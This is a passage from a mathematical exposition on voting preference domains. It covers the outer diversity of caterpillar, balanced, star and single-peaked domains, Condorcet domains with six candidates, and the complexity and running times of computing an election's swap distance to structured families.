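where the fractions run over the odd numbers up to m. Their sum has a compact form in terms of the harmonic number H_m = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m. The fractions in H_m with even denominators add up to half of H_floor(m/2), where floor means rounding down, so subtracting that half leaves 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + .... Converting the average distance to outer diversity then gives the formula of Faliszewski and colleagues:

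outer diversity = 1/2 + 1/(m-1) - (H_m - H_floor(m/2)/2) / (m(m-1))

For m = 4, the odd fractions add up to 1 + 1/3, and the formula gives 1/2 + 1/3 - 1/9 = 0.722. For m = 8, they add up to 1.676, and the formula gives 0.500 + 0.143 - 0.030 = 0.613. Both results agree with the values found by going through all rankings. As m grows, the result approaches 1/2. Sorting the two halves of v, as in the earlier argument, showed only that outer diversity stays above 1/2 when m is even.

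The limit is 1/2 because being able to choose the end halves the number of steps at every large node. A candidate is on average about q/2 steps from any fixed end of its group but only about q/4 steps from the nearer end.

### Why balanced trees do worse

The root of a balanced tree divides the candidates into two halves. Choosing which half goes on top saves few swaps, because a random ranking rarely places one half much higher than the other.

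To make this precise, suppose the groups at a node have a and b candidates. In a random ranking, the number of the ab cross pairs in which the left group's candidate is on top averages ab/2. The cost at the node is the smaller of this number and ab minus this number, which is ab/2 minus the number's deviation from its mean. Every pair of candidates belongs to one node, so the products ab add up to m(m-1)/2 over the whole tree, and

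outer diversity = (sum over all nodes of the average deviation) ÷ (m(m-1)/4)

The variance of the number of cross pairs limits the deviation. Each pair contributes 1/4 on its own. Two pairs that share a candidate x tend to go the same way, because x is above both of the others or below both in four of the six possible orders, and this gives them a covariance of 1/12. Pairs with no candidate in common are independent. The variance is therefore

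ab(a+b+1)/12

For two groups of n candidates, the standard deviation grows like n^1.5 and the number of pairs like n^2, so the standard deviation falls from 22% of the 16 pairs at n = 4 to 1.8% of the 262,144 pairs at n = 512. For a single candidate against q-1 others, the standard deviation stays at about 29% of the pairs however large q is.

The average deviation is never larger than the standard deviation. Each level of a balanced tree has twice as many nodes as the level above but groups of half the size, so its standard deviations add up to about 71% of the total for the level above. The total over all levels is therefore at most a constant times m^1.5. Dividing by m(m-1)/4 shows that outer diversity is O(1/√m), so it tends to zero as m grows.

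The published proof reaches the same result but relies on the false claim that the smaller groups at all the nodes contain at most m candidates in total. With eight candidates, they contain 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. Adding up level by level, as above, avoids this mistake and also gives an estimate of the constant. Since the number of cross pairs is approximately normally distributed for large groups, outer diversity is close to 1.57/√m when m is a large power of two.

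### The best and worst trees

The average cost at a node depends only on the sizes of its two groups, not on the shapes of the trees below. Faliszewski and colleagues use this to find the best tree of every size. If X(a, b) is the average cost of separating groups of a and b candidates, the smallest possible average distance for a tree with m leaves is

M(m) = min over t from 1 to m-1 of { X(t, m-t) + M(t) + M(m-t) }

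with M(1) = 0. Taking the maximum instead of the minimum finds the worst tree. Both versions take O(m^4) time, again because of the table A. With six candidates, there are only six different binary trees, so we can compare them directly:

| How the tree splits the six candidates | Average distance in swaps | Outer diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5, then 1 and 4, then 1 and 3 (caterpillar) | 2.63 | 0.649 |
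| 1 and 5, then 1 and 4, then 2 and 2 | 2.80 | 0.627 |
| 1 and 5, then 2 and 3 | 2.93 | 0.609 |
| 2 and 4, then 1 and 3 | 3.10 | 0.587 |
| 2 and 4, then 2 and 2 (balanced) | 3.27 | 0.564 |
| 3 and 3 (balanced) | 3.27 | 0.564 |

For every number of candidates up to 100, the caterpillar has the highest outer diversity of all binary trees and a balanced tree has the lowest. Nobody has proved this for all numbers of candidates. Faliszewski and colleagues also generated every binary tree with up to 16 leaves and found that taller trees tend to have higher outer diversity. The correlation between height and outer diversity was at least 0.896 for each size from 4 to 16 leaves.

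Faliszewski and colleagues suggest replacing one leaf of a balanced tree with a caterpillar, and expect the resulting outer diversity values to lie densely between 0 and 1/2. This follows from the deviation formula. If the caterpillar contains a fixed fraction f of the candidates, then in the limit its nodes contribute f^2/2 and the rest of the tree contributes nothing. Varying f therefore gives every limit between 0 and 1/2. For example, with half of the candidates in the caterpillar, outer diversity tends to 1/8.

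### Stars

The distance from v to the star domain is max(p-2, 0), where p is the position of the centre. All m positions are equally likely, so the average distance is

(1 + 2 + ... + (m-2)) / m = (m-1)(m-2) / (2m)

and outer diversity is 1 - 2/m + 4/m^2, which tends to 1. The star domain contains only a fraction 2/m of all rankings. That share tends to zero, yet the rankings outside the domain are so close to it that it covers the space almost completely.

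This table gives values for the three domains when m is a power of two:

| Candidates | Star | Caterpillar | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.722 | 0.667 |
| 8 | 0.813 | 0.613 | 0.486 |
| 16 | 0.891 | 0.558 | 0.354 |
| 64 | 0.970 | 0.515 | 0.186 |
| 1,024 | 0.998 | 0.501 | 0.048 |

Unlike the other two, the star domain is not a Condorcet domain. Faliszewski and colleagues computed outer diversity for single-peaked domains on every tree with three to nine candidates. The star always scored highest, and trees with longer paths between their leaves scored lower. With six candidates, every tree except the axis allows more rankings than the largest Condorcet domain.

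### Domains with too few members

A domain whose size is at most polynomial in m cannot stay close to most rankings. This applies to every single-crossing domain and to Euclidean domains in any fixed number of dimensions.

Start with one fixed ranking. The distance to it from a random v is the sum of the numbers in v's Lehmer code, which are independent, and its mean is m(m-1)/4. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that v is at least x swaps closer than this is at most

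exp(-6x^2 / m^3)

For a domain with |D| members, the probability that v is this close to any of them is at most |D| times as large. Choosing

x = √(m^3 × ln(m|D|) / 6)

makes that product 1/m. So all but a fraction 1/m of the rankings are at least m(m-1)/4 - x swaps from the whole domain, and

outer diversity ≤ 1/m + 4x / (m(m-1))

which shrinks like √(log(m|D|) / m). If |D| is at most a polynomial in m, its logarithm grows only like log m, so outer diversity tends to zero. For single-crossing domains with 10,000 candidates, the limit is about 0.085.

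Faliszewski and colleagues prove the theorem in a longer way. They divide all the rankings as evenly as possible among the domain's members and bound the average distance within each share. The earlier paper had covered only domains whose size stays below a constant. A lemma in *Rate-Distortion for Ranking with Incomplete Information* leads to the same conclusion. An average distance of at most r requires more than

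m! / (B(r) × (r+1))

members, where B(r) is the number of rankings within r swaps of a fixed one. With only polynomially many members, B(r) would have to be a sizeable share of m!, and by Hoeffding's inequality this happens only when r is close to half the maximum distance.

The bound depends on the logarithm of the domain's size, so it tends to zero for any domain that grows more slowly than exponentially. For domains with 2^(m-1) members, log(m|D|)/m does not tend to zero, so the bound no longer helps. The caterpillar and balanced domains both have this size, but the limit is 1/2 for one and 0 for the other.

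### The single-peaked domain

The single-peaked domain also has 2^(m-1) members. Its outer diversity, computed exactly, is 0.432 for eight candidates, and Faliszewski and colleagues estimated it at 0.039 for 1,000 by sampling. Both values fit 1.22/√m, which gives 0.431 and 0.039, but two matching values don't prove the formula. As of October 2026, Faliszewski and colleagues had no proof that the outer diversity tends to zero as the number of candidates grows. They believed it does, partly because it falls below the balanced domain's outer diversity in their plots.

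The limit is zero, and two uses of Hoeffding's inequality are enough to prove it. This argument is not in their papers. We can draw v by giving every candidate c an independent random number x_c between 0 and 1 and ranking the lowest number first. We then build a single-peaked ranking from the bottom up, as the dynamic program does. Placing c while w other candidates remain unplaced adds one swap for each of them that v ranks below c. Given x_c, this adds w(1 - x_c) swaps on average.

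Each step removes one end of an interval of the axis, so there are only m(m-1) different steps, although they combine into 2^(m-1) rankings. Let d = √(2m ln m). By Hoeffding's inequality, the cost of any one step differs from its average, w(1 - x_c), by more than d with probability at most 2/m^4. So with probability at least 1 - 2/m^2, the cost of every step is within d of its average, and the total cost of every single-peaked ranking is then within md of the sum of its steps' averages.

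**Bounding the sum.** The sum of w(1 - x_c) over all steps equals

m(m-1)/4 + sum of w(1/2 - x_c)

The second part equals the sum of m-1 subtotals, one for each of the first m-1 steps, where each subtotal adds up 1/2 - x_c over the candidates placed so far. This is because a candidate placed with w others waiting appears in exactly w subtotals. Each subtotal covers some candidates from the left end of the axis and some from the right, and there are fewer than m^2 such combinations. By Hoeffding's inequality, all the subtotals are between -d and d with probability at least 1 - 2/m^2, in which case the second part is at least -md.

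With probability at least 1 - 4/m^2, then, every single-peaked ranking is at least m(m-1)/4 - 2md swaps from v. Outer diversity is therefore at most

4/m^2 + 8d/(m-1)

which shrinks like √(log m / m). It cannot shrink faster than 1/√m, because the axis and its reverse alone give an outer diversity of about 0.53/√m. The fit of 1.22/√m is consistent with both limits.

The proof works because there are few possible steps, which also makes the nearest ranking easy to find. It extends to the circle, with arcs in place of intervals, and to trees with a fixed number of leaves, where the number of connected sets is polynomial in m. All these domains tend to zero too. The proof does not apply to the star, which has exponentially many connected sets.

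The caterpillar avoids this for a different reason. Its next candidate can go to whichever end of the ranking fits it better. In a single-peaked ranking, by contrast, the lowest free place must go to one of the two outermost remaining candidates on the axis, and the other must be placed later, before any candidate further inside on its side. Candidates that fit a low place and candidates that don't therefore average out over long stretches of the axis.

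### All Condorcet domains with six candidates

If the caterpillar were always the best Condorcet domain, no Condorcet domain could do better than its limit of 1/2. Faliszewski and colleagues tested whether it is the best for six candidates, using a complete list of the maximal domains.

The list comes from Akello-Egwell, Leedham-Green and colleagues (2023), in *Condorcet Domains of Degree at most Seven*. They counted domains that differ only in the candidates' names as one, and found 31 maximal Condorcet domains with four candidates, 1,362 with five, 256,895 with six and, using a supercomputer, 171,870,480 with seven.

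Their algorithm builds domains from the conditions in Sen's theorem. For each triple of candidates, a never-top, never-middle or never-bottom condition excludes one of the three from first, second or last place among them. Renaming the candidates can always put the ranking c1 c2 ... cm in the domain, which leaves six of the nine possible conditions for each triple. Six candidates form 20 triples, so there are 6^20, or about 3.7 × 10^15, combinations. The algorithm chooses a condition for one triple at a time and keeps the rankings that satisfy all the conditions so far. It abandons a branch when the result can no longer be maximal, and it makes no new choice when earlier conditions settle the next triple.

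The caterpillar's outer diversity of 0.649 is the highest among the domains with six candidates and more than seven standard deviations above the average. Very small domains cannot have high outer diversity. Eight of the maximal domains have only four rankings, and the counting argument used earlier for random sets shows that no set of four can exceed 0.454.

Outer diversity correlates much more strongly with the number of never-middle conditions (0.714) than with domain size (0.345). With three candidates, however, a single condition of any kind gives the same outer diversity, 0.778, because it excludes two of the six orders, both one swap from an allowed order. The kinds differ only when conditions on several triples combine.

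Faliszewski and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that domains without never-middle conditions are more tightly packed. For up to seven candidates, the maximal domains that need only never-top and never-bottom conditions are exactly the connected ones, in which one can get from any member to any other by single swaps without leaving the domain. There are 9,939 of them with six candidates, and they tend to have lower outer diversity than other domains of the same size. One example is the single-peaked domain, which has a never-bottom condition for every triple. Another 39 maximal domains share this property, not all of them based on a single axis, and the single-peaked domain has the highest outer diversity of the 40.

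At the other extreme, 12 domains satisfy only never-middle conditions. Six are the group-separable domains in the table above, with 32 rankings each. The other six have 16 rankings each and slightly lower outer diversity. Outer diversity ranges from 0.564 to 0.649 among the group-separable domains because their trees have different shapes. The number of conditions is the same for all of them, since each has never-middle conditions on all 20 triples.

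With seven candidates, Faliszewski and colleagues used a random 1% of the domains, plus all members of the special families, and reached similar conclusions. They take the results as strong evidence that the caterpillar is the best Condorcet domain for any number of candidates, but they have not proved it.

Other measures of diversity rank domains differently. *Local Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (2024) counts how many different orders of each set of k candidates appear in a domain. By this measure, the largest Condorcet domain is also the most diverse when there are few candidates, but with seven or more, some smaller maximal domains are more diverse. For fixed k and sufficiently many candidates, no Condorcet domain has more than 2^(k-1) orders for every set of k. The single-peaked, caterpillar and balanced domains all reach this number, because restricting any of them to k candidates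 gives a smaller single-peaked or binary group-separable domain. The three therefore have equal local diversity, while their outer diversity tends to 1/2 for the caterpillar domain and 0 for the other two.

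## The distance from a whole election when the domain is not given

So far, every distance has been to a domain with a known axis, tree or list of rankings. Data from a real vote rarely come with an axis, so measuring how close an electorate is to being single-peaked requires finding a single axis for all the voters.

For an election with rankings v1, ..., vn, the cost of a domain D is

swap(D, v1) + swap(D, v2) + ... + swap(D, vn)

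and the distance from the election to a family of domains, such as all the single-peaked ones, is the lowest cost of any domain in the family.

*Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* gives an example with five candidates and 202 voters. A hundred voters rank a b c d e, another hundred rank e d c b a, and the last two rank a b c e d and e d c a b. On the axis a, b, c, d, e, the last two voters need one swap each, for a total distance of 2. On any other axis except the reverse of this one, the ranking shared by at least one of the two large groups is not single-peaked, so the total distance is at least 100.

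Once the axis is known, the O(m^2) program finds each voter's distance separately, so computing the total takes O(nm^2) time. The difficulty is the number of possible axes, which is 20,160 for eight candidates and about 1.2 × 10^18 for twenty, if an axis and its reverse count as one. Escoffier, Lang and Öztürk's 2008 algorithm checks in O(mn) time whether any axis has a total distance of zero, but finding the best axis when none fits perfectly is much harder.

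### Which families are hard

The table shows what researchers know about deciding whether an election is within d swaps of each family.

| Family | Complexity | Published hardness for a fixed number of voters |
|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | NP-complete | 8 voters |
| Single-crossing | NP-complete | Open |
| Group-separable, caterpillar | NP-complete | 4 voters |
| Group-separable, balanced | NP-complete | Open |
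| Group-separable, any binary tree | Open | Open |

*Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* proves the single-peaked result by a reduction from Kemeny scores. The reduction puts a long block of extra candidates above every ranking and another below it, then adds a reversed copy of every ranking. The blocks are so long that the allowed swaps must leave some candidate t in the upper block and some candidate b in the lower block untouched. Ignoring the rest of the two blocks, t is last in half of the votes and b in the other half, so they must be the two ends of the axis. A voter whose favourite is at an end has to rank the candidates in order along the axis. All the original rankings must therefore become identical, and the minimum number of swaps needed to achieve this in both copies is twice the Kemeny score.

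### From Kemeny scores to caterpillars

In their paper on nearly group-separable elections, Faliszewski and colleagues also start from Kemeny scores. Their proof relies on the fact that if two members of a caterpillar domain end in the same two candidates in opposite orders (... x y and ... y x), they rank all the other candidates in the same order.

To see why, take the candidate that hangs from the root. It must be first or last in each ranking. It cannot be x or y, since each of those is second to last in one ranking. It cannot be last, because x or y holds that place, so it is first in both rankings. Removing it leaves a smaller caterpillar, and the same argument applies until only x and y remain.

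Given n rankings and a budget of d swaps, the reduction adds new candidates to the bottom of every ranking. It first adds f1 to f(d+1) in the same order for every voter. Below them, it adds g1 to g(d+2), in increasing order for the first voter and in decreasing order for everyone else.

With only d swaps, neither g1 nor g(d+2) can get past all the f candidates. These two also cannot change their relative order, because d other candidates are between them. If we ignore the f candidates and the other g candidates, every vote ends in g1 and g(d+2), and the first voter ranks them in the opposite order from the rest. In a caterpillar domain, all voters must then agree on the original candidates, and making them agree takes at least as many swaps as the Kemeny score.

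That many swaps are also enough. The tree can split off the candidates one by one, starting with the original candidates in the common order, then the f candidates and then the g candidates. Every voter ranks each candidate in the first two groups above all the candidates not yet split off. The first voter does the same with the g candidates, while the other voters rank each g candidate below those that remain.

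For example, the rankings a b c, b c a and c a b are only one swap from a caterpillar domain. Changing the first to b a c is enough, because b then never comes second. The original three rankings have a Kemeny score of 4, and with d = 4 the reduction turns them into an election with 14 candidates that is exactly four swaps from the nearest caterpillar domain.

The reduction keeps the number of voters the same, and computing Kemeny scores was already known to be hard for four voters. The 2026 proofs for three voters, described earlier, therefore lower the number in the table from four to three, and likewise lower the number for single-peaked elections from eight to six.

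### Balanced trees and other cases

For balanced trees, the proof starts from a different problem, choosing k vertices on each side of a bipartite graph so that together they touch at least t edges. This proof requires many voters. To find out why a result for few voters is hard to obtain, Faliszewski and colleagues studied simpler domains that keep only part of a balanced tree's structure.

One of these domains requires every ranking to put the same half of the candidates on top and allows any order within each half. As in the exact calculation of average distances, the number of swaps needed to move a group to the top depends only on the sum of its positions, so the half that needs the fewest swaps consists of the m/2 candidates with the lowest total positions over all voters.

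If each voter may put either half on top, as at the root of a balanced tree, the problem becomes NP-complete. An algorithm can still solve it when there are few voters by trying all 2^n ways to choose which of the n voters to reverse and then using the simple rule. If the ranking consists of fixed pairs of candidates and only the order within each pair is free, the problem is NP-complete even with four voters. Balanced trees combine both features, so neither result determines the problem's complexity for them.

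For group-separable domains in general, where the tree can have any binary shape, nobody has found a hardness proof or a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the distance. Bredereck, Chen and Woeginger (2016), in *Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?*, proved that the corresponding deletion problems, finding the fewest voters or the fewest candidates to remove to make an election group-separable, are both NP-complete. For single-crossing elections, the voter problem is solvable in polynomial time and the candidate problem is NP-hard, while for single-peaked elections the reverse is true.

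The hardness proof for single-crossing elections came in two steps. *Correlating Preferences and Attributes* (Lakhani, Peters and Elkind, 2019) proposes a way to measure how well an attribute such as income or education explains voters' preferences. It orders the voters by the attribute and counts the swaps needed to make the election single-crossing in that order. Deciding whether a given number of swaps is enough is NP-complete. Lakhani, Peters and Elkind wrote that the proof extends easily to the case where the voters can be put in any order, but Faliszewski and colleagues did not find the extension entirely trivial and supplied a proof. For each gap between neighbouring voters, they add a block of d+2 candidates at the bottom of the rankings, in one order for everyone before the gap and in the reverse order for everyone after it. The first and last candidates of a block are too far apart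 to change places within the budget of d swaps. Each block therefore forces all the voters before its gap to stay on one side of all the voters after it, which leaves only the original order and its reverse.

If the budget is k swaps for each voter instead of a total, single-crossing elections are easier than single-peaked ones. *On Recognising Nearly Single-Crossing Preferences* (Jaeckle, Peters and Elkind, 2018) gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for every fixed k. It tries every possible first ranking. In a single-crossing election, at most one ranking can be at each distance from the first. Voters who start at the same distance from it can therefore end up with at most 2k+1 different rankings, few enough to enumerate. But even for k = 1, the bound on the running time is (nm)^10 times a further polynomial.

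### Dynamic programming over sets of candidates

For group-separable domains, the best tree can be built from the bottom up. The cost of separating two groups of candidates does not depend on the shapes of the trees below, so the algorithm needs to remember only the lowest cost for each set of candidates. For a set X of three or more, this is

Best(X) = min over all splits of X into L and R { S(L, R) + Best(L) + Best(R) }

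where S(L, R) adds up, over all voters, the smaller number of swaps that puts L above R or R above L. Sets of one or two candidates cost nothing.

For each split the algorithm considers, every candidate is in L, in R or outside X. There are 3^m such assignments, and the total time is O(3^m mn). With eight candidates, there are 6,561 assignments, compared with 135,135 different binary trees.

In a caterpillar, L is always a single candidate, so each set has at most m splits and the time falls to O(2^m mn). For balanced trees, only sets whose size is a power of two matter, and the time is O(2.83^m mn). With 20 candidates, 2^m is about a million and 3^m is about 3.5 billion.

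No similar shortcut has been published for the other two families. Faliszewski and colleagues try every axis for single-peaked elections and every maximal domain for single-crossing elections.

### Branching on forbidden patterns

A second approach suits elections with many candidates but few errors. A single-peaked election never contains either of two patterns, and every election without them is single-peaked:

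- Three voters each rank a different one of the same three candidates last among the three.
- One voter ranks a and d above b, and b above c, while another ranks c and d above b, and b above a.

Group-separable elections also have two forbidden patterns. In the first, three voters rank three candidates, and each voter puts a different candidate in the middle. In the second, one voter ranks four candidates a b c d and another ranks them b d a c. Miguel Ballester and Guillaume Haeringer proved both characterisations in 2011.

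Each of these patterns consists of six statements of the form "this voter ranks x above y". If an election contains a pattern, any repair must make at least one of the six statements false. The algorithm tries each statement in turn, requires that voter to rank y above x from then on, and looks for the next pattern.

The algorithm can reverse two candidates who are not neighbours in a voter's ranking, so the voter's preferences may no longer form a ranking. For example, reversing only a and c in the ranking a b c leaves a above b, b above c and c above a. The algorithm must then reverse at least one more pair in the cycle. It never undoes a commitment, so it has at most two pairs to try.

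Every step uses up one swap of the budget, because the swap distance counts reversed pairs. The search is therefore at most d steps deep, and its running time is a polynomial times

- 6^d for single-peaked and group-separable elections,
- 8^d for caterpillar elections, which have a further pattern with eight statements,
- 9^d for single-crossing elections, whose two patterns have eight and nine statements.

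The method works for any family with a finite list of forbidden patterns. It settles an open problem from the survey by Elkind and colleagues, in the version where distance is the total number of swaps. Balanced trees need a separate algorithm. Forbidden patterns cannot describe this family, because removing one candidate from a balanced election leaves a number of candidates that does not fit the tree.

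In the example with 202 voters, d is 2 and the search has at most 36 branches at its deepest level. But d is the total over all voters, so if 96 voters are each four swaps from the nearest domain, d is 384 and the bound is 6^384, or about 10^299 branches.

### Running times in practice

Faliszewski and colleagues timed several algorithms for the caterpillar family on elections with 96 voters and up to 20 candidates. They drew the votes from the Mallows model and stopped any run that reached 15 minutes. The dynamic program was usually the fastest, except when the voters nearly agreed. The search for forbidden patterns was the slowest, slower even than the brute-force method of trying every caterpillar.

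A search designed for caterpillars did much better, although its worst-case bound of about (2d+2)^d is larger than 8^d. It guesses which candidate hangs from the root and moves that candidate to the nearer end of every vote. One guess can use a swap in nearly every vote, whereas each step of the pattern search uses one swap in total.

Integer programming was too slow to be practical, which surprised Faliszewski and colleagues because it usually works well on such problems. Their integer program has a variable for the order of each pair of candidates in the tree, one for the order of each pair in each repaired vote, and one for which end each candidate takes in each vote. With eight candidates and 96 voters, it has 3,484 yes-or-no variables, while the dynamic program needs only 256 table entries, one for each set of candidates.

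### How far elections are from each family

The main experiments used elections with eight candidates and 96 voters. One set formed a map of elections, a picture that places two elections close together if few swaps make them identical after renaming candidates and voters. The farthest election on the map was 5.01 swaps per voter from the nearest group-separable domain, out of a possible 28.

Faliszewski and colleagues then generated 1,000 elections from each of many models. The table gives the average distance per voter for some of these models. For the Mallows model, the number in brackets is the spread around the central ranking, from 0 for identical votes to 1 for independent random rankings.

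| Source of the votes | Caterpillar | Balanced | Any group-separable | Single-peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallows (0.1) | 1.05 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Mallows (0.5) | 3.99 | 4.62 | 3.98 | 3.67 |
| Mallows (0.7) | 4.66 | 6.07 | 4.66 | 5.35 |
| Independent random rankings | 4.82 | 6.57 | 4.82 | 7.00 |
| Random points in a square | 2.88 | 3.69 | 2.59 | 2.81 |
| Random points in five dimensions | 3.88 | 5.09 | 3.82 | 4.29 |
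| Single-crossing | 2.76 | 3.39 | 2.48 | 1.63 |
| Random members of a caterpillar domain | 0 | 6.48 | 0 | 6.01 |
| Random members of a balanced domain | 3.12 | 0 | 0 | 3.13 |

The row for independent random rankings is closest to the averages in the earlier sections. For a fixed domain with eight candidates, those averages are 5.4 swaps for the caterpillar, 7.2 for the balanced tree and 8.0 for the single-peaked domain. Choosing the best domain for 96 voters lowers them by only 0.6 to 1.0 swaps, because independent votes have little in common that a domain could be chosen to fit. The gain would shrink to zero as the number of such voters grew. In all 1,000 of these elections, no group-separable domain was closer than the best caterpillar.

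When votes are correlated, the averages over all rankings predict the distances poorly. At a spread of 0.1, the caterpillar is the worst of the families in the table and the single-peaked domain is the best. This is probably because most of these votes are within a swap or two of the central ranking c1 c2 ... c8, and the domains differ in how many of its neighbours, the rankings one swap away, they contain. On the axis c7, c5, c3, c1, c2, c4, c6, c8, the central ranking and all seven of its neighbours are single-peaked. A balanced domain that contains the central ranking includes only four of the neighbours, and a caterpillar domain only one. The caterpillar's members are spread widely over the space of rankings, which helps when votes are scattered but not when they are tightly clustered.

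As agreement weakens, the caterpillar replaces the single-peaked family as the domain that is most often closest. At a spread of 0.5, the single-peaked family is the closest in about 94% of elections, and at 0.7 the caterpillar is the closest in 99%. For random points in a square, a group-separable tree other than the caterpillar is the closest in 58% of elections and a single-peaked domain in 33%.

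Faliszewski and colleagues also tried to compute distances for 3,685 real elections with 3 to 15 candidates from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and succeeded for 3,102 of them within an hour each. Elections based on sports results were mostly closest to group-separable domains, often caterpillars, while those based on charts were more often closest to single-peaked domains. One dataset supplies 2,710 of the 3,685 elections, so the overall totals mainly reflect that dataset.

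### Whether the winner survives

A small change in the votes can still change the result. Faliszewski and colleagues took 200 elections from each of several models, replaced each election with the closest one in each family, and compared the winners before and after. They counted a replacement as successful if at least one original winner still won. They used three voting rules: plurality, which counts first places; Borda, which compares average positions; and Copeland, which counts wins in pairwise majority contests.

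Replacements succeeded at least half the time overall, and more often when the original election had more structure. Caterpillar replacements were the least likely to succeed under plurality and Copeland, even though they often required the fewest swaps, but they did about as well as the others under Borda. Balanced replacements succeeded most often under Copeland, and single-peaked ones did under plurality.

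The shape of the tree explains at least part of the caterpillar's poor result under plurality. The candidate at the root must come first or last in every vote. If 96 voters have independent random rankings of eight candidates, each candidate starts with about 12 first places, but moving the root candidate to the nearer end of each vote gives it about 48. It then almost always wins, whoever won before. But in a balanced domain, every candidate comes first in the same number of rankings.
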